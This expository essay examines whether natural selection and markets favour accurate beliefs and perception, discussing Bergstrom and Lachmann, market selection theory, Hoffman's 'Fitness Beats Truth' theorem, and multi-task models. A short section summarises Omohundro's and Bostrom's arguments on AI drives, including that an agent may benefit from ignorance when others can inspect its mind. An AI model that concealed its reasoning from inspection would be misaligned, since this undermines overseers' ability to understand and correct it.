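A lineage multiplies each generation, much as winnings do when they are reinvested in the next bet. In *The fitness value of information*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2018) model organisms that live for one year and must develop early for either a wet year or a dry one. Those that develop for the wrong environment leave no offspring, so a genotype that always prepared for wet years would die out in the first dry one. If 60% of years are wet, the genotype that takes over in the long run has 60% of its members develop for wet years and 40% for dry ones, however many offspring a correct match brings. A perfect forecast would nearly double the factor by which this genotype multiplies each year. The natural logarithm of that factor would rise by 0.673, which is the entropy of the environment, a measure of how uncertain the year is. A partly reliable cue would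 raise it by the mutual information between the cue and the year.

In this model, 0.6 is the proportion of a genotype's members that take one of two forms. A random developmental switch would be enough to produce this split, so no single organism needs to hold a probability of 0.6.

The close match between payoff and probability also depends on the model's assumption that all the organisms face the same weather. Bergstrom and Lachmann leave out risks that strike individuals separately, such as predation. If each organism had its own independent wet or dry year, a large lineage would average over these risks and grow fastest by preparing every member for the environment with the higher expected number of offspring. Rough probabilities would then be enough, as they were for the frog.

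Milder penalties have a similar effect. Suppose an organism built for dry years has 65% of full success in a wet year, and one built for wet years has 35% in a dry year. Under Bergstrom and Lachmann's formulas, a mixture of the two types is then best only if the chance of a wet year is between about 0.55 and 0.84. Below that range every member should prepare for dry years, so a lineage that behaved as if the chance were 0.1 would do no worse than one that acted on the true chance of 0.5.

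In *Redefining Fitness*, Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025) conclude much more generally that selection amplifies the type with the most accurate probabilistic "model" of its environment. They write a type's fitness in environment e as α(e) · p(e | s), where α depends only on the environment and p(e | s) is the type's model. The type's long-run growth is then a term common to all types, minus the entropy of the environment, minus the relative entropy of the type's model from the true probabilities.

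Much of that conclusion comes from how fitness is defined. Each type's probabilities must add up to one, so no type can do better than another in every environment, although real variants can, for instance by digesting food more efficiently. The "model" also need not correspond to anything inside the organism, because it is a summary of how well a type does in each environment.

Taylor, Tishby and Bialek (2007) argue in *Information and fitness* that an organism can reach a given average growth rate over a range of conditions only if its internal variables, such as the activity of its genes, carry at least a certain number of bits about those conditions. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) models individuals that replicate in a fluctuating environment. In that model, each additional bit brings a smaller gain than the last. If carrying each bit also reduces growth by a constant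 amount, selection will stop short of the most accurate representation that an organism could have.

### When markets favour accurate traders

The market selection hypothesis is that wealth flows to the traders with the most accurate beliefs, and that prices come to reflect those beliefs. Blume and Easley's 2008 survey illustrates it with traders who bet against one another instead of against a bookmaker. In each period, either state A or state B occurs. Everyone saves the same fraction of their wealth and divides it, in proportion to their beliefs, between an asset that pays only if A occurs and one that pays only if B occurs. The price of the first asset is then the average of the traders' probabilities for A, weighted by wealth. After each result, wealth shifts among traders by the same rule a Bayesian uses to shift probability among hypotheses, so market prices change as a Bayesian's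 probabilities would.

A Bayesian who starts without the true hypothesis can't learn it, and such a market can't settle on the true probability if no trader believes it. Suppose the true chance of A is 0.6, traders with 60% of the wealth believe 0.5, and the others believe 0.75. The price starts at the true value, 0.6. But the belief in 0.5 has the lower relative entropy with respect to the truth, so its holders end up with all the wealth, and the price moves to 0.5. As *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out, a market that selects the most accurate trader loses the accuracy it could have gained by balancing opposite biases.

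Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved a version of the hypothesis for traders who differ in more than their beliefs. If some traders have correct expectations and all are equally patient, then everyone who survives in the long run has correct expectations. In 2006 Blume and Easley extended this to all economies with bounded resources and complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible state at every date. When each period is independent of the last, a trader's fate depends on the survival index

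s = ln β − D(p‖q),

where β is the weight the trader gives to the next period relative to the present one. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses everything. Attitudes to risk drop out, but patience does not. If the accurate bettor who believes 0.6 has a β of 0.85 and the rival who believes 0.8 has a β of 0.98, their indices are about −0.163 and −0.125. The rival takes over, and the price settles at the wrong value of 0.8.

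Slow learners also lose wealth to faster ones. Among equally patient Bayesians who all eventually discover the truth, those with more unknown quantities to estimate lose almost all their share of wealth over time. The loss is gradual, with one extra quantity reducing a trader's relative wealth by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of periods.

If markets are incomplete, traders with false beliefs can end up richer than accurate ones. In an example from Blume and Easley's survey, two traders start with equal wealth and can save only by buying a single asset. One correctly expects it to double his money, and the other expects it to triple. The optimist saves more, and after ten periods the accurate trader has less than 2% of their combined wealth. He falls behind because no asset lets him bet against the optimist's mistake. In a more complicated version where the traders' beliefs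 overlap, adding the missing assets drives the optimist out of the market. The optimist's belief is a useful fiction for building wealth, but the accurate trader made no mistake by his own standards, because he preferred to spend more early on. But Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, note Sandroni's observation that even in incomplete markets, traders with correct beliefs do well if they value wealth by its logarithm, as Kelly's gambler in effect does.

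Economists have also argued that mistaken traders can prosper by taking more risk. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, describe two assets that pay the same certain dividend, one of which is in fixed supply. "Noise traders" have false and changeable beliefs about the fixed-supply asset's future price, which make that price unpredictable. Better-informed investors know that the asset is mispriced, but they bet cautiously because they must sell after one period and the mispricing could worsen before then. Their caution lowers the price. Moderately optimistic noise traders hold more of the asset and can earn a higher average return than the better-informed investors, purely by bearing a risk that noise traders create.

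Blume and Easley object that a higher average return does not ensure survival, and the overconfident bettor's 28,900 is an example. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) makes a stronger claim. It finds that noise traders who misjudge how variable returns are, and whose trades do not affect prices, can come to hold most of the wealth with a probability close to one. Blume and Easley reply that prices would respond if such traders grew dominant, and that better-informed traders might then profit from the noise traders' errors.

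Blume and Easley also dispute the idea that noise traders can flourish as a group while each of them is likely to fail. If a million bettors believe 0.6 and a million believe 0.8, each with their own coin, the overconfident group would probably hold about forty times as much wealth as the accurate one after 50 rounds, thanks to a few very lucky members. With enough further rounds, even the luckiest would fall behind, and Blume and Easley regard this long run as the correct test. It is the correct test of who eventually survives, but over a limited period a large group of overconfident bettors can be well ahead.

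Real traders have limited time. In the model of *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), people die and newcomers replace them, so those with accurate beliefs often die before they profit from them. Prices follow the views of the rich, who were right in the past. Accurate information also may not be worth buying when other traders already have it. Blume and Easley cite a model by Emanuela Sciubba in which informed traders pay for their information and uninformed traders survive alongside them.

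### Accurate belief as an instrumental goal

An agent that understands the value of evidence has a reason to seek it before selection rewards it for doing so. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), Stephen Omohundro argues that AI systems able to improve themselves will want to clarify their goals and understand themselves. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent with almost any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on a particular island, has reason to improve its reasoning and gather many kinds of information. Probabilities and payoffs are separate inputs to expected payoff, so better probabilities can serve very different payoff functions. Accurate belief then becomes an instrumental goal, which the agent pursues for the sake of something else.

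This argument requires an agent that plans and can foresee the benefit, whereas a lineage of frogs can acquire a better gauge without any frog wanting one. It also has the same limit as Good's theorem, which is that free evidence has positive value only if it might change what the agent does. The sand counter therefore has reason to learn about tides but perhaps none to learn about medieval poetry. Bostrom makes the same point about consistency. An agent whose probabilities break the rules of probability theory will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, but it may have little reason to remove every inconsistency if it never meets a bookmaker clever enough to offer those bets.

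The assumption that gathering evidence uses no resources matters most in practice. Bostrom accepts that an agent may prefer less knowledge if learning takes time, storage or effort, or if it can rely on expert advice. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. He also accepts that an agent may gain from not knowing something if others can inspect its mind, and that some agents may have final goals that include ignorance of certain facts.

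An agent will want evidence as long as it expects to use it well, but it benefits only if it does use it well and has the right probabilities for how the evidence arises. The frog that interprets its tastes backwards would give up as many as two and a half young for each taste, although each taste leaves it with six and a half fewer on average.

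## The theorem that fitness beats truth

An agent that can get accurate evidence without giving up anything else, and uses it well, can expect to gain from it. Donald Hoffman and several co-authors argue that natural selection nevertheless tends to drive accurate perception to extinction. They support this with simulations in which different ways of perceiving compete, and with several theorems, the best known of which they call "Fitness Beats Truth".

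### Perception as a desktop

Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop, where a text file may appear as a blue rectangle in the bottom corner. The file itself is neither blue nor rectangular, and it isn't in the corner of the machine. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash argue in *The interface theory of perception* that our senses work the same way, and that seeing objects in space therefore gives us no reason to think that reality consists of objects in space.

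In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) compare space-time to a computer desktop and physical objects to its icons, which a person creates by looking and discards by looking away. They also compare ordinary objects to the experiences of Michael Watson, who felt shapes in his hands when he tasted things. Mint felt like tall, smooth, cool columns of glass. Watson learned something about the taste from the columns, though they didn't resemble mint. Prakash and colleagues consider a red onion on a table just as much a construction.

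Icons can also mislead. A jewel beetle can recognise a mate by a crude cue that beer bottles also have. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* notes that such a cue may persist indefinitely if there are few enough bottles in the wild.

Prakash and colleagues hold that perception does not reflect the structure of the world, even within the range where the senses work. This goes much further than the familiar point that the senses have limits.

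### Contests between ways of perceiving

Mark, Marion and Hoffman tested the idea with evolutionary games in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (2010). In the simplest game, two agents choose in turn among three territories, each with 1 to 100 units of food. An agent's payoff is the food in its territory minus the energy it spends on information, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common. An agent called Truth sees the exact amount of food in each territory. An agent called Simple sees a territory as green if its food exceeds a threshold and red otherwise, and takes a green one if it can.

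With the best threshold, about 58, a Simple agent that chooses first gets an average of 69.7 units, according to the formulas. It would get 75.5 with exact knowledge and 50.5 by choosing at random. Simple gets more than three quarters of the possible gain over random choice with three bits of information, while Truth uses about twenty.

Simple also chooses first whenever it meets Truth, because seeing more is assumed to take more time. Going first is enough to make Simple the better strategy even if information uses no energy. Simple gets 69.7 against a Truth agent, compared with 63.0 for another Truth agent, and 59.1 against a Simple agent, compared with 55.1 for Truth. In more complex versions of the game, who goes first is random.

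Truth can eliminate Simple only if gathering information uses up a small enough share of its payoff, and the limit depends on the environment. With seven territories and four resources that vary independently, the limit is 11.6%. If the resources are perfectly correlated, it falls to about 1%, because a colour that reveals the amount of food then reveals the amounts of the other resources too.

Simple's percepts are coarse but not false, since green always means more food than red. To test percepts that scramble the order, Mark and colleagues changed the payoff to a bell curve that peaks at 50 units. They added two agents with three colours each. The "critical realist" must assign its colours in order, with red for small amounts, yellow for middling ones and green for large ones. The "interface" agent can use green for the best amounts, yellow for the next best on both sides of the peak,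 and red for both extremes. The table gives each strategy's average payoff against an interface agent.

| Strategy | Information is free | Information costs Truth 10% of its payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 64.46 | 58.01 |
| Critical realist | 59.05 | 58.66 |
| Interface | 61.77 | 61.38 |

When using information carries no penalty, Truth drives out both rivals. The interface agent takes over once Truth's penalty exceeds about 4.3% of its payoff, or 2.8% with thirty territories and 0.5% with thirty resources. Mark and colleagues conclude that natural selection *can* drive truth to extinction, but explicitly deny having found that it always does.

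More than three quarters of what the game deducts from Truth's score is for storing payoffs rather than for perceiving. The formula includes a deduction for storing the payoff of every quantity an agent distinguishes, and Truth stores a hundred. Without that deduction, and with the same deduction per bit for perceiving, Truth would beat an interface agent by about 63.0 to 61.4. An accurate perceiver also need not use nearly so much memory, because a bell curve can be stored as two numbers, its peak and its width.

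Information that lowers an organism's fitness when the organism gathers it may still be worth having, because it can raise fitness in the long run. Angelucci considers such information in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?*

The two three-colour agents have the same costs, so costs do not affect the comparison between them. However, Mark and colleagues define interface strategies to include every critical realist strategy, so the best three-colour interface cannot do worse than the best three-colour critical realist. Their contest measures how much an agent loses if it has very few percepts and must keep them in order. That loss shrinks as the number of percepts grows. In the version where more food is always better, agents with ordered, evenly spaced categories gained nothing from more than about ten boundaries, even when the extra information had no cost.

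### What the theorem compares

The theorem sets aside the cost of information, so it promises a more general result than the games. It assumes that an organism knows how common each state of the world is, how likely each state is to produce each percept, and what payoff each state brings. Two organisms compete for territories that they know only through their percepts, and they choose by different rules:

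- Truth finds the single most probable state behind each percept, looks up that state's payoff, and chooses the percept with the highest one.
- Fitness-only averages the payoff over the whole posterior for each percept, and chooses the percept with the highest average.

In the 2017 preprint of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, the theorem is that, over all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least

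(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1),

where |X| is the number of percepts. Strict dominance means that Fitness-only does at least as well as Truth against either kind of opponent, and better against at least one. In a very large population, it then eliminates Truth. The bound is one half for five percepts, 7/9 for ten and 97/99 for a hundred. The abstract of the version published in 2021 likewise states that the advantage of Fitness-only increases with the number of percepts.

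The preprint illustrates the theorem with an organism that can eat three kinds of food, w₁, w₂ and w₃, and has two percepts, x₁ and x₂.

| Food | Prior | Payoff | Chance of x₁ | Chance of x₂ | Posterior after x₁ | Posterior after x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| w₂ | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| w₃ | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/13 | 3/5 |

The posteriors come from Bayes' rule. Percept x₁ occurs with probability 1/7 · 1/4 + 3/7 · 3/4 + 3/7 · 1/4 = 13/28, and w₂ contributes 9/28 of this, so its posterior after x₁ is 9/13. The expected payoffs are

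E(x₁) = 1/13 · 20 + 9/13 · 4 + 3/13 · 3 = 5,

E(x₂) = 1/5 · 20 + 1/5 · 4 + 3/5 · 3 = 6.6.

Fitness-only chooses x₂. Truth takes x₁ to be w₂, which is worth 4, and x₂ to be w₃, which is worth 3, so it chooses x₁, the worse option, and gets 5 on average. Truth identifies the right food 64% of the time, the highest rate possible with these percepts, but it ignores w₁, the most valuable food, because w₁ is never the most probable. If w₁ were worth less than 7 instead of 20, x₁ would be the better option and both strategies would choose it.

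### Using probabilities and discarding them

Hoffman and his co-authors say Fitness-only makes no attempt to estimate the true state of the world. It doesn't settle on one state, but it does use the probabilities of all three foods, which it calculates by the same rule and from the same priors as Truth. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* also points out that the two animals receive the same sense data, and that Truth looks for the peak of a probability distribution while Fitness-only averages over it.

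These probabilities have to be right. A Fitness-only organism that swapped the probabilities of x₁ and x₂ would choose x₁ and get 5, the same as Truth. If w₁ were worth only 5, the expected payoffs would be about 3.85 for x₁ and 3.6 for x₂. Truth would then correctly choose x₁, while the mistaken Fitness-only organism would choose x₂ and do worse. The theorem compares an organism that uses all its accurate probabilities with one that discards most of them before it acts. The frog that judged the murky pool by its average salinity made a similar mistake.

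An organism does not need to calculate any of this. An inborn preference for x₂ over x₁ would work just as well, and selection could establish it in an animal with no internal probabilities. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* accepts that the fittest animal only has to act *as if* it had done the Bayesian calculation. But the preference for x₂ succeeds only because it fits the real frequencies of the foods. Its success shows that an animal can do without a detailed representation, but not that a false one would help.

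Many vision scientists hold a view similar to the Truth strategy. They treat seeing as a search for the scene most likely to have produced an image, aided by assumptions such as that light usually comes from above. According to the preprint, choosing the most probable state is the best policy if every error is equally bad, but in the example, missing the food worth 20 is far worse than confusing the other two. The result therefore counts against any theory in which perception passes on a single best guess and action relies on that guess alone.

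Hoffman and his co-authors go further and conclude that the whole idea of inference to an objective world is misguided. They grant for the sake of argument that perception infers states of such a world, then show that an organism does better if it doesn't pick out a true state. But the winning strategy relies on that inference as much as the losing one. Only the last step, in which the Truth strategy reduces the probabilities to one guess, has proved harmful.

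### The counting step in the proof

Let F(x) be the expected payoff of percept x, and let x_F and x_T be the first choices of Fitness-only and Truth. By definition, no percept has a higher expected payoff than x_F, so F(x_F) ≥ F(x_T). If the two first choices differ and there are no ties, Fitness-only gets more than Truth would against either opponent. If they are the same, the preprint does not specify the result. Completing the proof requires the probability that the first choices coincide.

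With n percepts, there are n ways for the strategies to choose the same one. The preprint divides this by n! / [2!(n − 2)!], the number of ways of pairing percepts, and gets

n ÷ [n(n − 1)/2] = 2/(n − 1).

Subtracting this from one gives the bound in the theorem. But for two percepts, as in the preprint's example, the probability of a match comes out as 2, which is impossible. The formula is wrong because its denominator, n(n − 1)/2, counts only pairs of *different* percepts and so leaves out the matches counted in the numerator. If each strategy chose independently and with equal chances among the percepts, there would be n² equally likely combinations, and a match would have probability 1/n. The corrected bound would then be 1 − 1/n, which favors Fitness-only more than the original does.

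The choices are not independent, however, because both strategies use the same posterior and payoffs. Suppose that each of two percepts can come from three states of its own, with posteriors 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and that the payoffs of all six states are drawn independently from the same bell curve. The strategies then agree about 86% of the time, rather than the 50% expected from independent choices. More percepts would make agreement less likely, at a rate that depends on how much uncertainty the percepts leave about the state.

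In the extreme case where each percept comes from exactly one state, both strategies make the same choice whatever the payoffs. In a finite world with a hundred such percepts, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates is therefore zero, but the formula gives at least 97/99. The probability depends on how payoffs vary among the states that can produce each percept, as well as on the number of percepts. The preprint specifies no probability distribution over payoff functions.

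A simpler result holds without any counting. When Truth and Fitness-only want the same territory, the preprint calculates Truth's payoff as if each had an even chance of getting it, but calculates Fitness-only's payoff as if it always had to take its second choice. If both payoffs are calculated with an even chance, Fitness-only does at least as well as Truth against either opponent, for every payoff function and every prior. Again leaving ties aside, it does strictly better whenever their first choices differ, or their first choices match and their second choices differ. This is because no rule can have a higher expected payoff than the rule that maximises expected payoff on the same information. Good's theorem on free evidence relies on the same fact.

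### Payoff functions drawn at random

In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash and colleagues use a different argument that concerns only payoff functions. They imagine a creature that sees only two shades of grey. If more food is always better, it benefits from seeing light grey where there is plenty and dark grey where there is little. If a medium amount is best, those percepts are useless, because each shade covers both good and bad places. A rival that sees light grey for medium amounts and dark grey for both extremes does better, although its percepts don't preserve the order of the amounts. Prakash and colleagues conclude that selection favours percepts that preserve a structure in the world only if the payoff function preserves it too.

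They then ask how often that happens. With n states of the world and m possible payoffs, there are mⁿ payoff functions. They leave out the (m − 1)ⁿ functions that never reach the highest payoff, because those give organisms no chance of full success. About 2 · C(n + m − 2, m − 1) of the rest preserve or exactly reverse the order of the states, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For the frog's eleven salt levels and the six different payoffs in its series, this comes to 6,006 functions out of 313,968,931, or about one in 52,000. This share approaches zero as the number of states grows.

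The paper has similar theorems for rearrangements of objects, for rotations, and for the groupings of events to which one can assign probabilities. With twelve positions around a circle and twelve possible payoffs, only 12 of about 5.8 trillion functions preserve the structure of rotation.

These figures treat every function as equally likely, including one that gives the frog 20 young at level 5, none at level 6 and 19 at level 7. Prakash and colleagues defend equal weighting as standard and unbiased. They say anyone who prefers a different weighting must explain why the logic of natural selection requires it, and they doubt that anyone can. But chemistry could justify a different weighting, since a slight change in salinity usually has a slight effect on an egg.

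They also consider the suggestion that real payoff functions nearly preserve the structure of the world. They reply that such functions would come equally close to preserving countless structures that the world lacks. But some of those structures differ from the real one only by swapping two neighbouring salt levels, and an animal whose percepts matched one of them would still be nearly right.

In the case of order, the conclusion about payoffs doesn't need the counting argument. Prakash and colleagues point out that too little or too much oxygen can kill people, and that blood glucose and ultraviolet light also have a best range. The step from payoffs to perception is weaker. With a third shade, their creature could see dark grey for little food, mid-grey for a medium amount and light grey for plenty, and eat wherever it saw mid-grey. Its perceptions would preserve the order of the food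 amounts, and it would do as well as the rival whose perceptions scramble that order.

A payoff function with a peak in the middle therefore favours scrambled percepts only if percepts are scarce or use up resources. Even then, the advantage may disappear if the same percepts must serve several goals, which is why Dalla Riva treats the theorem as a special case that covers only a single task.

### Accuracy about payoffs

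Jonathan Cohen's main objection, in the exchange on Leiter Reports, is that both strategies in these contests are accurate. The losing agents accurately represent amounts of a resource, and the winning agents accurately represent payoffs. When the interface agent in the 2010 game sees green, the territory is among the best on offer. On this view, Mark and colleagues showed that an animal with few percepts should use them to represent payoffs, which doesn't support the idea that misrepresentation is useful. The objection applies even better to the theorem, because Fitness-only values the two percepts at exactly their expected payoffs, 5 and 6.6.

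Prakash and colleagues have two replies. The first defends Hoffman's view that one can judge a percept's accuracy without knowing what it represents. They point out that their proofs do not assume that perception represents anything, and that an error-correcting code can let someone detect that a message changed in transmission without knowing what it means. One simple code adds a final digit so that every message contains an even number of 1s. Someone who receives 1011 then knows that a digit is wrong. But the receiver can detect the error only by knowing which strings the sender was allowed to use. The dispute about the frog's red signal is over what the equivalent standard for perception should be.

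Their other reply is that percepts aren't accurate about payoffs either. Selection needs only good-enough solutions, so a simple rule of thumb will do if it yields higher payoffs than competitors' rules. This may well be true of real animals, but the theorem doesn't support it, because the theorem's winner computes expected payoffs exactly and can lose if it gets them wrong. Experiments would have to determine how rough an animal's sense of payoffs can be. The reply is also in tension with the same paper's claim that physical objects are compressed codes for payoffs, since even a code that leaves out a great deal has to carry some information about what it encodes.

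Hoffman does not count accuracy about payoffs as veridicality, so the interface agent's green is not veridical by his standard. It doesn't follow that the agent is mistaken about anything.

### Whether the theory undermines itself

Biologists arrived at the theory of evolution by observing organisms, the resources they compete for and, later, their DNA. If we don't perceive these things as they are, an argument that starts from evolution seems to undermine its own premise. Prakash and colleagues answer that natural selection has an abstract core (variation, selection and retention), sometimes called "Universal Darwinism", that doesn't assume DNA or organisms. Some writers also apply it to art, languages and social institutions.

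This protects the mathematics, because a theorem about whatever varies and undergoes selection would hold even if DNA did not exist. But to conclude that *human* perception misleads us, one must also accept that selection shaped human perception, and the evidence for that consists of fossils, breeding experiments and genes that people have observed. Even the abstract core assumes time and causality, since selection is a causal process that takes time, but Hoffman's essay for Edge counts both as adaptations of our species and not insights into reality.

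Measurement raises the same problem. Perceived loudness is roughly proportional to sound pressure raised to the power 0.67, so hearing preserves the order of pressures from low to high. Many psychologists regard such laws as evidence that the senses represent some structure accurately. Prakash and colleagues object that people measure air pressure with human senses and concepts too, so the law may only connect one kind of human experience with another. If this objection is good, it also applies to the oxygen levels they use to show that payoffs don't preserve order.

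Hoffman and his co-authors could instead argue that their opponents hold conflicting views by accepting both evolution and accurate perception. This argument would not require them to provide their own evidence for evolution. But a conflict between two views doesn't show which one to give up. Plantinga, who also claimed that evolution conflicts with reliable minds, used the conflict against naturalism, whereas Hoffman keeps evolution and gives up accurate perception. The theorem also doesn't establish that there is a conflict, because its winning strategy depends on accurate probabilities about the world.

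## One representation serving many goals

A frog that sees only whether a pool is good or bad for eggs loses nothing if laying eggs is all it does. But frogs also eat, and Berke and colleagues suppose that the most nutritious fly larvae live in fresh water. Say that a pool at salt level 2 offers 20 units of food and a pool at level 10 offers none. Both are bad for eggs, so this frog can't tell them apart. When it is hungry, it picks one at random and gets 10 units on average. A frog that can perceive the salt level gets 20 every time.

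Evolution could instead give the frog a percept tuned to food that separated very fresh pools from the rest. The frog would then choose poorly where to lay its eggs, because pools at levels 6 and 11 would look alike. Each percept merges pools that the frog must tell apart for the other goal. A single set of percepts that serves both goals must separate fresh, middling and salty pools, which amounts to a rough scale of salinity.

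### Evolving two colours under many payoff functions

Berke and colleagues simulated a thousand agents that saw each of eleven resource levels as one of two colours. The main experiment varied the number of payoff functions from 1 to 2,000, with 1,000 runs of 1,500 generations for each number. The payoff functions were random curves with a single peak. The researchers excluded curves that only rise or only fall, because those trivially favour accurate percepts. In each round, an agent faced one payoff function from the set and between two and eleven resources. It worked out which colour had the higher expected payoff under that function and took a resource of that colour.

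As before, a strategy counts as accurate if its colours preserve the order of the levels.

| Payoff functions | Runs in which an accurate strategy was the most common |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

Even the 8% had little to do with accuracy. In those runs the best resources lay near one end of the scale, so a strategy that separated good from bad also happened to preserve the order. With 2,000 payoff functions, 82% of all agents ended up with five levels in one colour and six in the other. Another 11% differed from an accurate strategy only in the colour of one level at an end of the scale. Accurate strategies had been rare at the start, and most mutations led away from them.

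An even split hardly helps the frog choose where to lay its eggs. If all levels are equally common, pools at levels 6 to 11 yield 11 young on average and pools at levels 1 to 5 yield 9.2. If green covers levels 4 to 8 instead and red covers both ends, green pools yield 17.6. The even split does best overall because it is of some use for a great many goals, although it is the best choice for few of them.

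Two very different goals can favor accuracy as much as two thousand random ones, because many of the random payoff functions were close to one another. In a further experiment, Berke and colleagues used only two payoff functions at a time and varied how much they overlapped. When the two were almost identical, 90% of runs ended with an inaccurate strategy. When they overlapped by about half, 91% of runs ended with an accurate one, and when they overlapped by about a tenth, all runs did.

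Both experiments assume that neighbouring levels have similar payoffs. Berke and colleagues accept that if a level's payoff were unrelated to its position on the scale, selection would favour no strategy over any other. Their simulations therefore don't answer Prakash and colleagues' counting argument, in which jagged payoff functions are no less likely than smooth ones. But Berke and colleagues do offer a reason to reject that premise: an animal would have no use for a sense of salinity if salinity had no orderly connection with success.

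The agents also start with knowledge that real animals would have to acquire. To calculate expected payoffs, an agent must know the current payoff function and which levels each colour covers. The simulations show that selection makes percepts accurate for agents that already understand their percepts, but not how agents come to understand them.

### If perception changed with the goal

The argument assumes that what an animal wants does not alter what it perceives, a premise psychologists call cognitive impenetrability. Berke and colleagues cite the persistence of illusions such as the Müller-Lyer, and argue that many apparent effects of goals on perception have other explanations. For example, some experiments found that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks, but the effect vanished when the experimenters gave people a different reason for wearing one. The question remains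 controversial, and Berke and colleagues claim only that if perception is impenetrable, then having many goals favours accuracy.

If one representation does not have to serve many goals, a frog could see pools as good or bad for eggs when it is ready to lay, and as rich or poor in food when it is hungry. Selection could then tune each way of seeing to its own payoff function, and Hoffman's argument would apply to each separately. Dalla Riva adds that if an animal could only partly adjust its perception, selection would push it towards a coarser kind of accuracy.

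A frog that could switch would still need accurate information about salinity. To see egg quality at one time and food quality at another, it needs receptors that respond differently to fresh, middling and salty water. Its nervous system would still have to distinguish these levels at a stage before the percept, even if its experiences of salinity were misleading.

A rich enough perceptual system could also avoid the conflict without switching. Berke and colleagues note that if an animal can perceive along more dimensions than it has tasks, each dimension can specialise in one task. For example, colour might stand for egg quality and brightness for food. Their result holds only if goals far outnumber the available dimensions, which they think is likely for humans. They are less sure about dung beetles, which may use a ball of dung for only one purpose.

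### Which distinctions a range of tasks requires

Dalla Riva replaces the simulations with a theorem. A task assigns a number, such as a payoff, to every state of the world. The agent sees only its percept and makes the best estimate of that number it can. The risk of a representation is the average squared error of these estimates over all states and tasks. It turns out to be a sum over the pairs of states that the representation merges:

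R = Σ [π(v) · π(w) / π(C)] · σ²(v, w).

Here v and w are two states that share a percept, C is the set of all states with that percept, and π gives probabilities. The last factor, σ²(v, w), is the squared difference between the two states' payoffs, averaged over the tasks. For salt levels 2 and 10, σ² is zero if the frog only lays eggs, because both levels yield 2 young. If the frog spends half its time looking for food, σ² is ½ · (2 − 2)² + ½ · (20 − 0)² = 200, and merging the two levels increases the frog's errors.

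A range of tasks *separates* two states if σ² is above zero for them, meaning they differ on some task the agent has a real chance of facing. A representation is ecologically veridical if it merges no separated states, and the theorem is that a representation has zero risk exactly when it meets this condition. It can merge any other states, so a bat and a monkey in the same forest could both have ecologically veridical representations while drawing different distinctions. Taking on new tasks never reduces the number of distinctions a species needs, and can increase it.

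In the four-state world of Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues, the states are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and agents may have to name the left digit, name the right digit, or say whether the two digits differ. Any two states have different answers on exactly two of these three tasks. If the tasks are equally common, σ² is therefore 2/3 for every pair, and only a representation that keeps all four states apart has zero risk. The averages below assume that the agent uses the best rule for each task.

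| Representation | Bits retained | Best score, left digit | Average best score, three tasks | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges 00 with 01, and 10 with 11 | 1 | 100% | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Merges 00, 01 and 10 | 0.81 | 75% | 3/4 | 1/6 |
| Merges 00 with 10 | 1.5 | 75% | 5/6 | 1/12 |
| Merges nothing | 2 | 100% | 1 | 0 |

The one-bit representation in the top row is no better than chance at the two added tasks, so it does much worse over all three than the 1.5-bit one. Any representation with three categories averages 5/6. An agent limited to two categories does best by separating one state from the rest, though this solves no task perfectly, much like the even split between red and green.

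The top two rows have the same risk but different scores, because risk measures squared error while the scores count correct answers. Dalla Riva's formula for the size of a loss holds only for squared error, so the ranking of imperfect representations may change with the measure. The condition for zero risk holds more generally, for any scoring rule under which an agent does best by giving its true probabilities.

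When there is only one task, the theorem gives a weak form of Hoffman's result. A representation that merges all states of equal payoff has zero risk, but so does one that distinguishes every state. Dalla Riva concludes that selection then does not favour full accuracy, and that mutation may determine which representation spreads.

### Weak selection for fine distinctions

Evolution may not maintain a distinction that an animal needs if the distinction matters too little. Dalla Riva simulated populations of 500 agents for 5,000 generations, with eleven states and enough percepts for each state to have its own. When the tasks separated every pair of states widely, about 63% of agents ended up with a different percept for each state. The share was about 17% when the hardest pair to tell apart was about a fifth as far apart, and near zero in four other families of tasks, where the hardest pair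 was closer still.

Even the inaccurate populations made only small errors. Their representations merged states that differed so little on every task that mutation destroyed the distinction faster than selection could restore it. A population can therefore perform almost perfectly on its present tasks without being ecologically veridical, though the distinctions it lacks might matter a great deal to a new task.

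The number of tasks per generation made little difference in these simulations because Dalla Riva draws new tasks every generation, so even a population that faces one task at a time encounters the whole range over 5,000 generations. This is consistent with the steep rise from 8% to 97% in the table above, because Berke and colleagues give each population a fixed set of tasks, and a larger set contains more variety. In both cases, selection favors accuracy because the tasks vary.

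The theorem also describes the best representation, which evolution may not reach. Dalla Riva proves that selection moves a large population towards the best representation that mutation can reach from the population's starting point. If development rules out the intermediate steps, the population may keep a worse one. The model also treats the tasks as given, although animals partly create their own tasks by building nests or moving to new habitats.

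### Hoffman and Singh's conjecture

In 2012, Hoffman and Singh conjectured that having many goals, and so more payoff functions, would not make perception more accurate. They saw "no principled reason why" it should, but left the question open until someone had worked out detailed mathematical models. According to Berke and colleagues, later work on the interface theory had still not produced such models by 2022. Dalla Riva presents the theorem as an answer to Hoffman and Singh's request for them.

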